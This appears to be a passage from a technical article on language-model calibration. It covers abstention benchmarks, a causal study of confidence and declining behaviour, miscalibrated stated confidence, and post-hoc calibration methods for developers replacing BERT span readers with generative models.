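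Scores have risen quickly. In early results from late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra led with 44 in September 2026. By the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 on a revised version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though the revision removed easy questions and lowered most models' scores.

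Two leading models reached their scores in different ways. The shares below follow from the published scores, accuracy and error rates, and are approximate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right but also gave over four times as many wrong answers. It would be the better choice if a wrong answer were no worse than no answer. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is less useful alone, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

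These scores measure whether a model declines to answer at the right times, not whether its stated confidence is accurate. AI companies also treat the two as related. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as part of honesty and describes it partly as not guessing when confidence is low. It reports that the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty, but this doesn't show how often its answers are right at a given level of confidence.

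In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to decline a question. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to decline and then with one. A model's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second, and the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as those of the other factors they tested.

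In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also changed the internal activity associated with confidence. The model declined to answer less often when they raised this activity and more often when they lowered it. Stated confidence also helped predict whether a model would decline, even though it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did. A model may therefore decline for reasons that its token probabilities do not fully capture.

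Recent models can still report poorly calibrated confidence on unusual tasks. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short handwritten answers to their writers' ages and genders. In the basic version of the test, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. For five of the six models, confidence was unrelated or inversely related to correctness. The study used only three texts, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

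### What carries over from span models

Calibration is defined and measured the same way for models that write their answers, and it still requires reliable labels. A correction is still specific to one model and one kind of question. Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to Llama's answer-token scores on GSM8K and applied it to GSMHard, which reduced ECE by 0.209. A correction fitted on GSMHard raised ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. A correction fitted to Qwen's answers on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same questions by 0.458.

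A small labelled set can be enough. In tests by Ma and colleagues, 50 labelled answers brought a large improvement, though easier datasets needed more. If a model is right 96% of the time, 50 answers contain only about two mistakes, too few to estimate how often high-confidence answers are wrong.

Temperature scaling carries over directly only when the model chooses from a closed list, such as the option letters in the medical study. In free text, changing the temperature while the model writes can change the answer itself, so it is safer to leave the answer alone and correct the final score. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling can both do this. Platt scaling converts the score to log-odds, multiplies it by one fitted number and adds another.

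MaxProb is a sensible starting point for span models, but its closest equivalent, the probability of the answer tokens, is a poor one for models that reason before they answer. Agreement between samples is a better first choice if the developer has enough compute to generate several responses. Otherwise, the mean token probability over the whole response, corrected using labelled answers, is worth testing.

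These 2026 studies mostly test knowledge and mathematics rather than reading a supplied passage, so a developer who replaces a BERT reader with a large language model needs to repeat the comparison on passages. If the token probabilities are available, the developer can also restore the closed list of possible answers by having the model score candidate spans, as Jiang and colleagues did.
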